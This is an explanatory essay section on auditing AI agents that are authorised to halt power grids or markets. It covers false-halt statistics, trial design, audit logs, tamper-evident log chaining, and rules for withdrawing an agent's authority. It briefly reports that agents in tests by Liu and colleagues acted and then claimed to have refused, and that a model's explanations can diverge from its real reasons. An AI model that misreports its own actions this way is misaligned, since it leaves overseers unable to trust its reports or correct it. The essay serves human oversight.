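If false halts occur independently at an average rate of *f* a year, the probability of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*fT*). This falls to 5 percent when *fT* is about 3. After *T* years without a false halt, an auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*T* a year. Showing that the rate is below one a year takes three years if there are no false halts, and longer if any occur.

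| False halts during the trial | Upper limit on the yearly rate | Trial needed to show fewer than one a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*T* | 3.0 years |
| 1 | 4.7/*T* | 4.7 years |
| 2 | 6.3/*T* | 6.3 years |

The operator has to set the length of the trial before it starts, because anyone who keeps extending a trial until the result looks good will sometimes get a good result by chance.

A good agent can easily fail this test. The three independent detectors in the running example would cause about 0.3 false halts a year. An agent with the same rate would have a 41 percent chance of getting through three years without one. Proving that its rate was below 0.3 would take ten years without a false halt, and the agent would have only a 5 percent chance of achieving that.

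Running the agent in many districts at once provides less evidence about false halts than it seems to. A year without a false halt in 30 districts shows that the rate in an average district is below 0.1 a year, which could still mean up to three false halts a year across all 30. The districts may also share a storm or a faulty data feed, and would then provide less evidence than 30 separate years.

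Evidence about missed halts accumulates even more slowly. With one emergency a year, a three-year trial would include about three. An agent that caught all three could still miss up to 63 percent of emergencies, at the same level of confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 5 percent, it would have to catch 59 in a row.

A simulator can produce 59 emergencies in an afternoon. It can also test rare combinations of failures and show which of two agents handles them better. But it can't show how often real emergencies happen or how the agent would handle a danger that nobody thought to include. It is also poorly suited to finding false halts, because ordinary days contain broken sensors, mislabelled equipment and maintenance mistakes that designers may not think to simulate. It makes sense to use simulation mainly to find missed halts and real recordings mainly to find false ones.

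In markets, shadow running would also miss any magnet effect, because traders have no reason to fear an agent that can't halt trading.

A model update can restart the count, because the new version may make different mistakes. An operator who installs a new version every six months will never reach three clean years. The operator can freeze the version in use, but will then miss improvements. Alternatively, the operator can run the new version through the recordings from earlier years, which may take only days, and have people examine every case where it disagrees with the old one. The operator should withhold some recordings from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the model until it passes. A replay can't supply readings that the new version would have requested but the old one didn't, so a new version should still spend some time in shadow running.

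### What the log has to contain

An auditor can't reconstruct a decision unless the operator recorded it properly at the time.

| What to record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every reading and message the agent received, with times | To replay the decision |
| The exact model version, instructions and settings | To test the same agent |
| The estimated probability of an emergency | To compare estimates with outcomes |
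| The written rule the agent invoked | To check that it had the authority |
| The alternatives it considered, including doing nothing | To see whether a smaller halt would have been enough |
| The agent's own account name | To tell its commands from those of staff |

The account name matters because an agent without its own account may act under an employee's credentials. Amazon's coding agent reportedly worked with an engineer who had unusually broad permissions. If an agent's commands appear in the log under an engineer's name, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the agent or the engineer issued them.

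The log also has to cover the times when the agent did nothing, or auditors won't be able to find missed halts. A power company can easily afford the storage. If an agent checks 1,000 readings every five minutes and each takes eight bytes, a year of readings fills less than a gigabyte. Recording them every second would take about 250 gigabytes a year.

The agent must not be able to change the log, which Rafy's safety gate protects by chaining its entries together. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later code, so the operator should regularly send the latest code to an outside party, such as the regulator. Chaining doesn't prevent false entries from being written, so the sensors and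 breakers should send their data directly to the log rather than through the agent.

CISA and its partner agencies also advise operators to keep logs of their AI systems. Replacing these logs with the agent's own explanation would be a mistake. In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents sometimes acted and then claimed to have refused. Even an honest-sounding explanation can be wrong, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision.

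An auditor can test an agent's explanation for a halt by changing the evidence it cites. If the agent attributes the halt to low voltage at one substation, the auditor can replay the decision with normal voltage there. If the agent still orders the halt, low voltage was not the deciding factor, or at least not the only one. Since some models give different answers to the same input, the auditor should run both versions many times and compare how often the agent halts.

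### When an agent should lose authority

PRC-004 requires owners to correct the causes of misoperations, but equipment can fail again before they finish. According to NERC, such repeat failures contributed to the rise in misoperations in the north-east in 2024. ReliabilityFirst warns that utilities also cause repeat failures by switching equipment back on quickly without properly diagnosing the problem. An agent that checks the grid every five minutes could repeat a mistake thousands of times in the 120 days that the standard allows for identifying a misoperation.

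An agent that halts infrastructure because of a fault in its own data, software or reasoning should need a person's approval for that kind of halt until someone has fixed the fault. If the evidence justified a halt that turned out to be unnecessary, it should count towards the agent's yearly rate of false halts but shouldn't by itself reduce the agent's authority.

The operator should set a limit on false halts before the agent starts work. For an agent expected to cause 0.3 false halts a year, two within a year would be reasonable. An agent that performed as expected would have about a 4 percent chance of reaching that limit in a given year, while one that averaged three false halts a year would have an 80 percent chance. An agent that reached the limit could still order small halts but would need approval for larger ones. If the false halts continued, it would go back to shadow running.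 The limit has to be higher for an agent that orders many small halts at low probabilities, because most of those are expected to be unnecessary.

If an agent halts too rarely, taking away its authority will make missed halts more common unless something else takes over. After a missed halt, the operator should therefore assign that type of emergency to fixed relays or a person on duty, and then find out whether the agent lacked data, underestimated the danger or hesitated to act. In the running example, a missed halt does as much harm as 20 false ones, so one missed halt should be enough to start this process.

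Missed emergencies and false halts need separate counts because a combined count would favor an agent that never halts. In the running example, such an agent makes one error a year, by missing the year's only emergency. An agent that catches the emergency but also orders four false halts makes four errors, yet does only a fifth as much harm. If developers trained the next version to reduce total errors, they would be teaching it not to halt. The percentage used for relays wouldn't expose the problem either, because an agent that never halts has no halts to divide by.

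The agent's authority should also lapse on a fixed date unless the operator renews it after an audit, and sooner if the log stops recording or the independent sensors fail. The relays or staff that take over must be ready before it lapses. If the authority lapses while the agent is shedding load, they need a list of the customers the agent has already disconnected and those it was about to disconnect next.
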